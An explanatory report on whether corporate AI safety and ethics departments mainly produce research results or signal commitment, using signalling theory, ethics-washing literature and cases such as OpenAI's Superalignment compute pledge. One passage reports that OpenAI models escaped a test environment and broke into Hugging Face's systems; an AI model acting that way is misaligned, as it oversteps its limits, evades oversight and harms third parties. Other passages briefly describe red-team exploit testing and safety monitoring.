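# Do Corporate AI Safety and Ethics Research Departments Exist to Produce Results or to Signal Commitment?

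## What these departments are and what the question asks

Most large companies that build artificial intelligence, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, also employ researchers to study the harm it might do. Some test whether a model would help a novice make a chemical weapon, while others study how models work internally or track how AI affects jobs. The groups have names like Responsible AI, Preparedness and Societal Impacts, and companies often rename and move them. In this report, a research department is any group that a company pays to study the safety, ethics or social effects of its AI, whatever its name.

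Critics think these departments exist mainly to make the company look responsible, which helps it avoid scrutiny from regulators and journalists. Defenders think the company wants the research itself, either because a dangerous or biased model is also a bad product or because its leaders simply want to know what the researchers find. Both sides can cite real departments that fit their view, partly because the departments differ so much.

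### The kinds of department

Ethics and fairness researchers study bias, discrimination and the values reflected in an AI system's answers. They write papers, develop tests for bias and advise product teams. At Google, many of them once worked in the general research division. In April 2024, the company announced in *Building for our AI future* that it was moving its Responsible AI research teams into Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled".

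Technical safety researchers look for ways to make a model do what its makers intend and to check that it does. They produce methods and papers. Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind*, an entry in an outside directory of safety research, lists teams at the company for interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), amplified oversight (helping people supervise systems whose work is hard to check) and loss of control, among others. At OpenAI, the safety teams are under the research side of the company. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) relayed a report that the chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff in July 2026 that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, in a new post as vice-president of research and safety. This was the second such merger in under two years.

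A third kind of group tests models for catastrophic risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers severe harms such as a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The testers produce evaluation results and a judgement on whether the safeguards are good enough. Who they report to has come into question at two companies.

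At OpenAI this was the job of the Preparedness team. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July and split its work by subject among senior staff in existing teams. But an OpenAI spokesperson told Constantin (*OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026) that the team still exists and that the leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Both accounts say that particular people are responsible for particular risks, but they differ on whether those people still make up a team.

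Google's case concerns where a safety team sits within the company. DIGITIMES, in *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026), reported that a responsibility team of about 90 people would leave DeepMind in early September for the global affairs organisation, closer to Google's lobbying and public policy work. The team assesses Google's Gemini models for chemical, biological, nuclear and other dangers. Some staff feared for its independence and its ability to spot risks in new models. According to Darth Sahara (2026), in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, Google says the team will keep its remit, access, headcount and freedom to publish outside the company.

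Social and economic impact groups study how people use AI and how it affects them. In March 2026 Anthropic put three teams into a new unit, the Anthropic Institute, led by co-founder Jack Clark, whose title became Head of Public Benefit. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society* reported that the unit had around 30 people. Two of the teams fit the description well. Societal Impacts publishes studies based on how people use Claude, the company's model, and Economic Research tracks AI's effect on jobs. The third, the Frontier Red Team, attacks and stress-tests models to find the limits of their abilities, which is closer to catastrophic-risk testing. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that in one project the team had Claude search the Firefox browser's code for security flaws, then tested whether Claude could work out how to exploit them.

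Responsible-AI offices, the last type, do less research and more reviewing. Microsoft's office wrote the internal rules that every AI project in the company has to follow, and its experts take part in reviews before release. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) lists more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses and nearly 2,500 of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026. Microsoft's documents differ on how the office relates to the board of directors. *Responsible AI*, an undated description of the programme, says the office "reports into" the board. The transparency report says responsible-AI leaders "regularly engage" with the board through one of its committees, while a council under the company's president and its chief technology officer holds quarterly oversight meetings. An outsider can't tell from these documents whether the office is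 better described as reporting to the board or briefing it.

Nor does a reporting line settle much by itself. Google moved researchers towards the model builders in 2024 and said this would make responsibility clearer. If closeness to the builders helps, then the 2026 move away from them looks bad; but critics of a safety team inside a laboratory can say just as easily that it answers to the people whose work it is supposed to judge. (Nothing shows that the people who moved in 2024 were the same ones who moved in 2026.)

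### Results and signals

A result is a finding or method that changes what the company, or anyone else, knows or does. The discovery of a security flaw is a result. A training technique that makes a model harder to misuse is also a result if someone adopts it or learns from it.

A signal is an observable act from which outsiders infer something they cannot see. Here they want to infer commitment, meaning the company's willingness to sacrifice some profit or speed when either conflicts with safety or ethics. A costly signal is credible because sending it would burden an uncommitted company more than a committed one.

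The same work can produce results and signal commitment. When a company publishes a paper on a weakness in its own model, other laboratories may learn from it, and a senator may see it as a sign that the company is candid. Anthropic says the goal of its Institute is to tell the world what the company is learning about the challenges of powerful AI, and that what the Institute learns will inform how the company acts. A department with that goal is meant to be visible, so its visibility is poor evidence that it exists for show.

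Independence is the researchers' freedom to choose questions, report what they find, publish it and speak about it without penalty. Influence is the difference between what the company did and what it would have done without the department. A group can have a lot of one and little of the other. Product teams may never read the work of researchers who can publish whatever they like, and a safety engineer whose recommendations are all adopted may have no right to tell the public about an earlier model's flaws.

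Influence is the harder of the two to observe, because it depends on what the company would have done otherwise. If OpenAI's researchers recommend a safeguard and the company adds it, they had influence only if the company would otherwise have left it out, added it later or built a weaker one. Formal procedures help a little in judging this. One such procedure is a release gate, a required safety decision that can delay or stop a product. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes a gate with one safety review before a model passes from research to use by staff and another before it goes to the public. But the people who study the risk may only advise on these decisions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, which the company's leadership "can approve or reject", and a committee of the board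 oversees the decisions.

### What "exists to" can mean

Ask why a department exists and you may get three different answers, all of them true.

The question of why a safety or ethics department exists can be about what its founders hoped it would do, why whoever controls the budget keeps paying for it, or what is different in the world because it is there. In ordinary talk, "it exists to do X" can mean any of these, and a good part of the disagreement over these departments comes from people who mean different things by it.

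Suppose a company hires some well-known ethicists because it wants a friendly newspaper story. The ethicists, having little else to do, write a review procedure. Product teams get used to it, the lawyers begin to rely on the paperwork, and after a few years it is awkward to release anything without a review. The motive was publicity and the effect is real influence. (The reason for survival has changed too, from press coverage to legal convenience.)

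Sincere ethics work can also go unused. *When There's no Fun in Funding*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, describes an ethicist who joins a project with a large technology firm and government representatives. He is told at the start that the team will put his recommendations directly into practice, but once work begins, his colleagues argue with them and set them aside, or simply ignore them. He was an adviser on a joint project, not a company employee, but it is easy to see how the same thing could happen to a department whose staff, and even founder, were sincere.

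A safety department can survive whatever the company's motives and whatever the department achieves. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the baseline requirements of California's law on frontier AI and of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. A company under such rules needs people who can assess severe risks and document the assessment, whether or not anyone in charge still cares what they find. OpenAI says that its own *Preparedness Framework* covers situations where its practices go beyond the law, and that may well be true. But once the law requires the work, a company's continued funding of it is weaker evidence of the company's convictions than it used to be.

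### Ethics washing, by intention and by behaviour

The critics' usual charge is ethics washing, a term modelled on greenwashing, or safetywashing when the subject is safety. Many writers define ethics washing by the company's aim. Carnegie Council, an ethics institute, calls it "feigning ethical consideration" to improve how others perceive a person or organisation. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) defines it as adopting the language of ethics to diminish public scrutiny and avoid regulation that would demand real concessions. Others define it by what the ethics does or fails to do. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, applies the label when ethics becomes "a reputational asset rather than a binding constraint".

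Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025) reviewed the scholarly definitions of the term in *How Can We Know if You are Serious?* As of April 2024, the database Web of Science held only 20 English-language documents with the term in the title, abstract or keywords, and 15 of them defined it. They found that the definitions fit one pattern, in which an organisation signals about ethics and also has an intention or behaves in a way that does not sufficiently match the signal. The intentions are public relations and forestalling regulation. The behaviours are exaggerating one's ethical record and failing to do what one's stated commitments require. Some definitions combine intentions and behaviours.

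The choice of definition matters only when motive and effect differ. A company that hired ethicists to get a newspaper story but ended up with a working review procedure is signalling under an intention-based definition, but not under a behavioural one, so long as it keeps its promises. A sincere company whose department changes nothing is signalling only under the behavioural definition.

Biddle and colleagues define ethics washing by behaviour, as signalling a commitment to ethics without acting in ways sufficiently aligned with that signal. They don't claim that talk of intentions is illegitimate. Their reason for focusing on behaviour is practical, and for an outsider it seems decisive. Nobody outside a company can see its motives, and its executives would profess good ones whether or not they had them. A company may not even have a single motive. The founder may worry about catastrophe,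 the communications office may like the headlines, and the finance department may have approved the budget for other reasons.

Their leading example is the external advisory council that Google announced in March 2019 to help it apply its AI principles. The members were unpaid outsiders who would have met four times a year, and Google's developers were free to ignore their advice. A critic can see from this design that the council could have stopped very little, without knowing what Google's executives wanted. The example is limited because Google dissolved the council after nine days, amid objections to its membership, before the company could show whether it would follow the council's advice.

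Biddle and colleagues would call such a council a symbolic department, one that advertises values but does not change what other units do. They test for this with a theory of power inside organisations. A related term, decoupling, describes a gap between an organisation's formal structures and policies and its daily practice, as when a company has a written review procedure but its engineers release products without following it.

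Oddly, under the behavioural definition, a company that behaves badly but never boasts of its ethics isn't ethics washing, because it has signalled no commitment to ethics. Biddle and colleagues don't say how closely deeds must match words to match "sufficiently". Accusations of ethics washing can also go too far. In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, Bietti (2020) warns that critics can become so used to companies misusing ethics that they dismiss ethics altogether. Such critics will treat every department as a sham and stop checking whether it is one.

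### Why "mainly" is a matter of degree

Few departments are likely to exist only to produce results or only to signal commitment. Microsoft's transparency report, for example, is a public document about earning trust and also a record of some 2,500 product reviews. The count does not show how many of those products changed as a result, which one would need to know to judge which purpose weighs more.

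A department's behavior can also vary from week to week. Biddle and colleagues imagine an office with real authority whose company lets products skip its review when a deadline is close. The office gets results on most days, but the company still falls short of what it advertises. Saying that a department exists "mainly" for show is a claim about how much of its work would stop if nobody outside were watching.

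Much of the available evidence hardly bears on those proportions. A company would hire good researchers and publish their papers whether it wanted answers or praise. An observation helps when one account makes it much more probable than the other does. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable it is, and for a pleasant paper on fairness that is probably close to one. The two accounts predict different behavior when researchers find something that would lose the company money, delay its work or embarrass it. So any test has to establish whether researchers are free to find unwelcome things and whether anything changes when they do.

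## When paying for research is a believable signal

An AI company that wants the public to believe in its commitment has much the same problem as an able job applicant. She knows how good she is, but the employer doesn't, and the other applicants all make the same claims. In "Job Market Signaling" (1973), the economist Michael Spence used education as an example to work out when employers can use a costly act to tell able applicants from the rest. Later economists extended the idea to companies, which may pay dividends to signal that they are profitable, as the Nobel Prize's page *A. Michael Spence* notes.

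### Spence's job market

Spence made the odd assumption that school teaches nothing useful. In Autor's *Education, Human Capital, and Labor Market Signaling*, an MIT lecture note, able workers produce 2 and less able workers produce 1, however long they spend at school. A year of school costs a less able worker 1 but an able worker only 0.5, perhaps because she finds studying easier or wins a scholarship. Employers can see how much schooling an applicant has but not how able they are.

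Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with slightly more than a year of school and 1 to everyone else. That much schooling costs an able worker a little over 0.5 and a less able worker a little over 1, so only the able worker will get it to earn an extra 1. Employers then find that everyone they pay 2 produces 2, so they have no reason to change the offer. Economists call this a separating equilibrium because the able and the less able behave differently, which lets employers tell them apart.

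This works only if employers ask for between one and two years of schooling. If they asked for less, the less able would go too, and if they asked for more, even the able wouldn't bother. Suppose half of all workers are able and employers reward just 0.4 of a year. Everyone goes, and employers pay everyone the average output, 1.5. In this pooling equilibrium, an employer learns nothing from an applicant's schooling. All the workers would be better off if none of them went and employers still paid the average, but any one worker who skipped it would earn only 1.

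### Two companies and two departments

In the corporate version, a company replaces the worker, commitment replaces ability, and a research department replaces school. The department separates committed companies from uncommitted ones only if it costs an uncommitted company more than it would gain from being believed, but is still cheap enough for a committed company to want it.

As an invented example, suppose being believed is worth 100 to any AI company, through lighter regulation and easier hiring. An independent department, whose researchers choose their questions and publish the answers, costs a committed company 40 and an uncommitted one 120. Both pay the same salaries, but the researchers will eventually find something wrong with a product, and this costs less for a company that would have wanted to fix it anyway. A department without independence costs either company 20, because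 it never finds anything that interferes with the company's business.

| What the company gains if outsiders believe it | Committed company | Uncommitted company |
|---|---|---|
| Independent department | 100 − 40 = 60 | 100 − 120 = −20 |
| Department without independence | 100 − 20 = 80 | 100 − 20 = 80 |

If outsiders can recognise independence and believe only companies that allow it, the committed company sets up an independent department and gains a net 60. The uncommitted company would lose 20 by copying it, so it doesn't. Outsiders can therefore tell the two apart.

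A cheap research department is not a believable signal of commitment because committed and uncommitted companies can both afford one. If outsiders thought that half of all AI companies were committed before they heard about the department, they should still think so afterwards.

From outside, though, an independent department and a cheap one can look much alike, since both have a web page and send people to conferences. If outsiders can't tell them apart, a committed company gets the same credit for either and saves 20 by choosing the cheap one. So even a committed company will choose a department without independence if credit is all it wants from it. A sham department is therefore weaker evidence that a company is uncommitted than it may seem.

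Neither company can easily close its department. Suppose outsiders' half-belief is worth 50 to each company and a cheap department costs 20, for a gain of 30. If outsiders take the lack of a department as a bad sign, a company that closed its own would save 20 but lose 50. Both companies therefore keep paying for a signal from which nobody learns anything, like the workers who all go to school for 0.4 of a year.

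The example so far leaves out any use the company has for the research. Suppose the findings of an independent department are worth 25 to the committed company, because they help it make a safer product. The department's net cost falls from 40 to 15, which is less than the 20 it would pay for a sham. It would then choose independence over a sham even if outsiders couldn't tell the two apart. (They couldn't give it any extra credit for this, of course.)

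### Why a good signal needs results

In Spence's model, schooling can signal ability even if it doesn't make workers more productive, because able workers find it easier. Research departments lack this built-in difference, since researchers and office space cost an uncommitted company about as much as they cost a committed one. Most of the difference in burden between the two therefore has to come from unwelcome findings and what the company then has to do about them.

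So a department can both produce results and signal commitment. It is a better signal if it can produce unwelcome results, at least to people who can see that it has this power. A careful regulator may be impressed only by real findings, while a careless audience will accept weaker evidence.

Official statements of principle are weak signals by this standard. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, argues that a company's declarations can't signal ethical intent on their own because they don't reliably accompany ethical behaviour. Rosenstock would also ask how hard a signal is to fake. A company can easily publish principles without following them. A series of papers criticising its own products is harder to fake, though the company could allow criticism of old products and block criticism of the new one.

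### When an uncommitted company pays anyway

The example assumes that being believed is worth the same to both companies, which may be wrong. A company that plans to cut corners has more to fear from regulators, so it may gain more from their trust. If being believed is worth 130 to the uncommitted company, it will pay 120 for an independent department and still come out 10 ahead. Outsiders would then see two independent departments and couldn't tell which company was committed.

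In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) describe the most severe form of this problem, which occurs between states. They ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it wouldn't use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. An aggressive state gains more from seeming restrained than a restrained state does, because being trusted gives it time to become strong enough to do as it likes. It will therefore match whatever a restrained state would spend to prove itself. An AI company is usually less free to betray that trust, since it will still need customers and staff the next year. But the more a company expects to gain from building a powerful system first, the more its situation resembles the one Patell and Guest describe.

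Intentions can also change after the signal, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. In Spence's model the worker's ability stays the same, but a government or a company can change its leaders, and leaders can change their minds. A company that honestly meant to bear a cost in 2023 may by 2024 have new leaders or a more tempting product to release.

Competition also makes expensive signals hard to keep up. Rosenstock observes that they may be incompatible with commercial success. In the invented example, a rival with no department has 40 more to spend on chips and engineers. If customers don't care about the difference, the committed company may fall behind or look for savings in its research department.

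### Four kinds of cost

How believable a signal is depends partly on when the company pays for it, and on whether it has to pay even if it keeps its word. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner distinguish four kinds of costly signal in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report for policymakers from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. (Helen Toner was then on OpenAI's board.) They take the four kinds from Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021), which is about how states make themselves believed.

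A company ties its hands when it makes a commitment that it would be harmed by breaking. CSET's example is a public promise to test AI models. Keeping such a promise is little burden to a company that wanted to do the testing anyway. A release gate ties a company's hands if the public knows about it and someone other than the chief executive controls it. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, from its safety committee in September 2024 and gave the committee power to delay launches until it was satisfied about safety. A company that overruled such a committee would risk a quarrel with it, but the quarrel would harm the company only if it became public.

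Publication rights work in a similar way. If a company promises researchers that they may publish what they find and then blocks an embarrassing paper, a researcher may resign and say why. If it keeps the promise, it has to accept the embarrassment.

A company pays sunk costs up front and can't recover them, whatever it does later. CSET gives large investments in testing facilities as an example, and the fee for recruiting a famous scientist is another. As Patell and Guest point out, sunk costs don't change which later action benefits the company most. A company that has built a testing laboratory is as free as before to ignore the tests, and outsiders learn only that it was willing to spend the money.

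Instalment costs also fall due whatever the company does, but later. Quek's example is a military base abroad, where construction is a sunk cost and maintenance an instalment cost. A safety team's salaries are instalment costs because they come due every month. So is its compute, the computing power needed to train and run AI models, because a product team can't use the chips a safety team is using that quarter. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner classify Anthropic's early restraint as an instalment cost, when the company held back its model Claude until a competitor had released something similar.

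Strictly speaking, though, headcount isn't an instalment cost if the company can dissolve the team. A government can close a military base too, but an AI company can reassign two dozen researchers much faster. The number of safety researchers is therefore some evidence of what the company is willing to pay for now, but weaker evidence of what it will pay for next year.

Reducible costs, the last kind, are up-front payments that the sender can partly recoup, depending on what it does next. A state that builds bomb shelters recoups some of the cost if it goes to war, because the shelters save lives. CSET's examples include investment in interpretable AI models. A company recoups some of this investment only if it uses the research to catch faults before release. The signal therefore costs a committed company less in the end, as Spence's model requires.

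Release gates and publication rights are probably the best of these signals, since both constrain a company most when it wants to ignore bad news. But they are hard to observe. A journalist can roughly count a company's safety researchers, but not the papers a manager talked them out of writing. Compute is somewhere in between. It costs every company about the same, but a committed company gets research it wants in return, so devoting a large enough share to that research could distinguish it from an uncommitted one. Outsiders would still need to know how much compute the researchers received.

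### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by its co-founder and chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. The team's goal was to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves, a problem the company called superintelligence alignment. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised to use "20% of the compute we've secured to date" on this problem over four years. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quoted Leike's remark on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

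OpenAI's pledge to give a fifth of its chips to the research looked like a strong signal. The pledge specified an amount and a deadline, and every product team at OpenAI would have liked to have those chips. A company that didn't care about the research would hate to give them up.

But the promise was vague about how much compute OpenAI would hand over, and when. A person familiar with the team told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that nobody ever set clear metrics. The team didn't know whether to expect 20% a year for four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the total in the fourth year. If OpenAI's chips in July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year (another invented number), 20% a year would come to 80 units over the four years, and 5% a year would come to 20. If most of the compute could wait until the fourth year, nobody could say for certain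 before the summer of 2027 that OpenAI had broken its promise. The promise also covered only the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the promised amount would become a smaller share of the total as the company bought more chips.

About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never got close to 20% under any interpretation. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more in between. According to these sources, OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, told the team about the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. Neither they nor OpenAI responded to Kahn's questions.

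Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". He said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for quite some time and had reached a breaking point. On 17 May OpenAI closed the team and moved the roughly 25 people still on it to other work there. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* relayed the company's explanation that it was "integrating the group more deeply across its research efforts". Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and said that the company needed to keep raising its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They wanted more testing of models then in development and less theoretical work on future ones.

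VentureBeat reported that US senators wrote to OpenAI that summer with questions about safety. OpenAI replied that the 20% had always been for safety work across the company, not for one team, and that it was keeping the commitment. Altman said much the same in a 1 August post that appears in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*, where the pledge is for "safety efforts across the entire company".

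OpenAI has a point about the team. In its 2023 announcement, it called Superalignment its "chief basic research bet" but also expected "many teams to contribute". The purpose of the compute is harder to reconcile with Altman's version. In 2023 the compute was for superintelligence alignment, and OpenAI described work on the safety of current models, such as ChatGPT, as additional. Altman's version seems to count both. It is quite possible that OpenAI kept the promise as Altman put it in 2024 and broke the one it made in 2023. Outsiders can't check either promise without an account of which work counts and how much compute it used.

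### What the promise was worth

The promise gave the public very little evidence of OpenAI's commitment when the company announced it. An uncommitted company could have published the same announcement, received the same press coverage and given the team whatever chips it could spare. It would have faced consequences only if someone inside complained.

OpenAI's employees were the people best placed to check the promise, but they had good reason not to complain. Kahn reported that people leaving the company had to sign agreements that let it take back their vested equity (shares they had already earned) if they criticised it in public. Altman said that he hadn't known about the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it and that the company was changing its paperwork. Still, employees could expect to risk a lot of money by talking about the promise, and Kahn's sources spoke anonymously, out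 of fear for their jobs or their equity.

OpenAI did eventually face bad press and questions from senators, which is how tied hands are supposed to work, but only after ten months had passed and both team leaders had left. An outsider who relied on the promise in the autumn of 2023 would have had no warning.

The promise may have been a better signal to researchers. The announcement was partly a job advertisement, and a recruit could soon find out how many chips the team had, though only after joining. Her best protection was that OpenAI would want to hire her friends later, which would be harder if she told them that the chips never came.

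OpenAI's motives are less clear. Five of Kahn's sources said the trouble with compute got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with the board to fire Altman and Altman returned within days. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the one person with enough standing in the company to argue for its share. This fits a promise that OpenAI made sincerely but failed to keep once Sutskever was gone, much like the type shift that Patell and Guest describe. But another source said the trouble had been there from the start, in which case OpenAI may never have planned to provide the compute. Anonymous accounts can't settle this. It may not matter much to someone deciding how far to trust a company's promises, since even a sincere promise is weak if it depends on one person's standing.

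The shortage doesn't mean the team existed for show, either. In December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, a small version of the problem people would face in supervising a system smarter than themselves. One source told Kahn that the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas, which suggests the team was trying to get results and could have got more with more compute.

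OpenAI has since reported a cost it is actually paying. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company paused some training for two weeks and introduced new monitoring for its riskiest work. The monitoring adds about 20% to the compute cost of the work it covers, and OpenAI says it won't bill customers for it. The similarity to the 2023 figure is a coincidence, since the new figure applies only to the monitored work and not to all of OpenAI's chips.

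A running cost like this is better evidence of commitment than a promise. But a month earlier, OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. After that, even an uncommitted company might well buy the same monitoring to protect itself from lawsuits, so the expense is weaker evidence than it would have been without the incident. The figure comes from OpenAI's own blog post.

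Outside checks could make such figures more believable. The blogger Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes agreements that OpenAI signed on 16 November 2026 with four independent assessors who will work inside the company. One of them, Apollo Research, will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Zvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. The first assessments cover how models behave and whether the safeguards work, so they wouldn't settle a dispute over how many chips a safety team received.

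## The case that the departments exist mainly for show

Some critics think the answer is obvious. Biopolitical Philosophy's *From Bioethics to AI Ethics* (2026), a blog post, calls it ridiculous to assume that "techno-capitalists" have a legitimate interest in ethics. On this view, they typically hire ethicists to rubber-stamp their latest project and refuse any change that would slow development or hurt profits. Behind the anger is an argument with four steps:

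1. A company gains from looking responsible.
2. A research department makes it look responsible even if the department has no influence.
3. Influence would cost the company money and time.
4. So a company that wants profit will fund the department and limit its influence.

A department can come to exist mainly for show without anyone lying. The researchers may be sincere, but if a manager turns down their requests one at a time, always for a decent commercial reason, the result is much the same as if the manager had wanted a sham from the start.

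### Who the company wants to impress

How much a company gains from looking responsible depends on its audience. *Big Tech's Capitalization of AI Ethics* (Parviainen, 2024) describes a "virtue economy" in which technology companies buy a good reputation from university ethics laboratories. In 2023, a $75,000 sponsorship of the main academic conference on fairness in computing included a logo at the venue and a mention in the opening and closing remarks. Customers are probably not the most important audience, because few people can have chosen a chatbot because its maker sponsored a conference, and a chatbot that gives dangerous answers will lose customers whatever the company's ethicists publish.

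Regulators are a more likely audience. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, argued that ethics had become the new "industry self-regulation", an easy option for governments that were unable or unwilling to write laws. His example is the in-house ethics team at Google's DeepMind, which had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis. On a conference panel, a member of the team repeatedly stressed how ethically the company was acting and blamed the British government for the data sharing. Wagner proposes six tests of serious ethics work, including independent outside oversight and a clear statement of what happens when a company's commitments conflict with the law. An in-house department can't pass the oversight test by itself, however good its researchers are.

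If companies funded ethics work to avoid regulation, though, they didn't entirely succeed, since California and the European Union have both adopted rules. Those rules might otherwise have been stricter or come sooner, but nobody can check. Wagner's explanation fits 2018 better than the present, when the law requires some of this work.

Scientists are another audience, because many want to publish and some will accept less money for a job that lets them. Comparisons between scientists can hide this trade-off, since the ablest get offers with both more pay and more freedom. Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) instead compared different job offers to the same person, using postdoctoral biologists who had received several. The offers that allowed more science tended to pay less, even among jobs outside universities. But *The Price of Silence*, a survey of 1,400 junior life scientists,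 found that the extra pay they would want for a job that restricted publishing varied widely. The abler and better trained wanted more, while some would have given up publishing for no extra pay.

If AI researchers are anything like biologists, letting the best ones publish helps a company recruit them, whatever it thinks of their papers. The company has to give them real freedom to publish, but it can do so without giving them any say over its products. A company that mainly wants to recruit could therefore end up with a department that publishes excellent papers but has no effect on what the company does.

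A company may also set up a department simply because people expect a respectable company to have one. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt many of their formal structures to gain legitimacy, whether or not these improve efficiency. Safety departments are among their examples, since a company without one risks looking negligent. Economists' analyses are another. They help make a company's plans look sound to investors, "though no one may read, understand, or believe them". If a plan fails, managers can point to the analyses as proof that they were prudent. An AI company could use a risk assessment in the same way.

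The official structure often gets in the way of daily work, so the organisation decouples the two. Managers delegate to professionals, leave goals vague and avoid inspecting the results. The theory fits schools and hospitals better than carmakers, whose customers can inspect the cars. An AI company resembles a carmaker because people test its product every day, but its safety department is more like a school because nobody sees the disasters it prevented. Managers may also prefer not to check whether it prevented any.

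### Looking responsible without influence

The guest post on Daily Nous tells the story, based on a real case, of a law professor it calls Sarah. A research project on digital surveillance invited her to be its ethics adviser. She refused because the project's aims and methods conflicted with human rights norms and with her own findings. A few months later she learned that the project had won its grant and had listed her as its ethics adviser, though she had no influence on its work.

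Companies can get the same benefit from a whole organisation. Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM, Amazon and others founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 to study good practice with universities and charities. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) reports that some of the non-industry members came to think they had no power in it and were there to make it look legitimate. Access Now, a human rights group, left after finding no sign that the partnership had changed its member companies' attitudes.

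Departments that exist for show tend to be exposed, however. Researchers who find that nobody listens can resign and say why, as Jan Leike did at OpenAI, and the company may then look worse than if it had never hired them. A powerless department therefore helps a company's image only while its staff keep quiet or outsiders don't ask how much influence it has. Meyer and Rowan thought that outsiders such as accreditors, trustees and government agencies often take an organisation's credentials at face value because doing so is less trouble than inspecting it.

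### What influence costs

Letting safety researchers influence products clearly costs a company money in some cases. It loses sales when it delays a launch, and monitoring like OpenAI's uses computing power. But some safety work pays for itself. A model that follows instructions more reliably is both safer and easier to sell, so a company would want its researchers to succeed at this even if it got no public credit. The cynical argument is much stronger for findings that would delay a product or make it less popular.

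Even a company that cares only about profit may give its researchers some influence, since their work could help it avoid expensive lawsuits. It will limit that influence to the point where any more would cost more than it brings in. Cynics can reply that competitors and impatient investors will push the influence close to zero. This seems right for a close race, in which a few months' delay may cost more than any fine. A company with a long lead or patient owners could resist the pressure for years.

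### The comparison with tobacco

Cynics have a precedent in tobacco-funded research. In 1954, after studies linked smoking to lung cancer, tobacco companies ran a full-page "Frank Statement" in more than 400 newspapers, saying that they put people's health above every other business consideration. They also set up a committee, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, to fund independent scientists. By 1986 it had provided more than $130 million for research, which had produced nearly 2,600 papers.

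Plenty of this research was good, as Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge, but most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. Lawyers usually chose the projects, and they turned down any proposal that acknowledged that smoking was dangerous or nicotine addictive. They preferred basic cancer science, or studies of whether keeping pet birds caused lung cancer. At a 1990 trial in Mississippi, jurors saw a list of all the universities and medical schools the council had supported.

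Abdalla and Abdalla argue that technology companies may fund universities to look responsible, sway the universities' decisions, steer scientists' questions and find friendly academics. They looked up the funding of computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Of the 33 who had published on AI ethics and whose funding they could trace, 19 (58%) had received grants or awards from a large technology company. The number rises to 32 if past jobs and student funding are included. They also checked the ethics workshops held from 2015 to 2019 at NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conference. All but one had an organiser with present or recent ties to a large technology company, and the exception's organisers included four heads of AI from big banks.

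The companies seem to have funded ethicists about as readily as they funded other AI researchers, so the 58% doesn't suggest a special effort to buy the ethicists. Among all the AI professors in the sample whose funding was known, 48 of 83 had received direct funding, which is also 58%. On the broader measure, the ethicists did have more ties, 97% against 88%.

Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge where the comparison fails. The public knows what the tobacco companies intended only because lawsuits exposed their internal documents, and nothing similar exists for technology companies. They therefore claim only that the technology companies' money distorts research, not that the companies intend it to. They also grant that most people think technology, unlike cigarettes, has done more good than harm.

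The comparison with tobacco companies is about universities, but a company has more control over its own employees than over a professor, so the worry about corporate influence is greater for an in-house department. However, AI companies have more reason than tobacco companies to want honest research. Tobacco companies could not make cigarettes harmless, so honest research could only hurt them, whereas an AI company can often fix what its researchers find and sell the improved model.

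### Warnings as advertising

Tobacco companies denied that their product was dangerous, while the leaders of several AI companies say openly that theirs might be. Cynics argue that even this openness is partly marketing, because when a department warns that a model could help someone build a weapon, investors also hear that the model is extremely capable.

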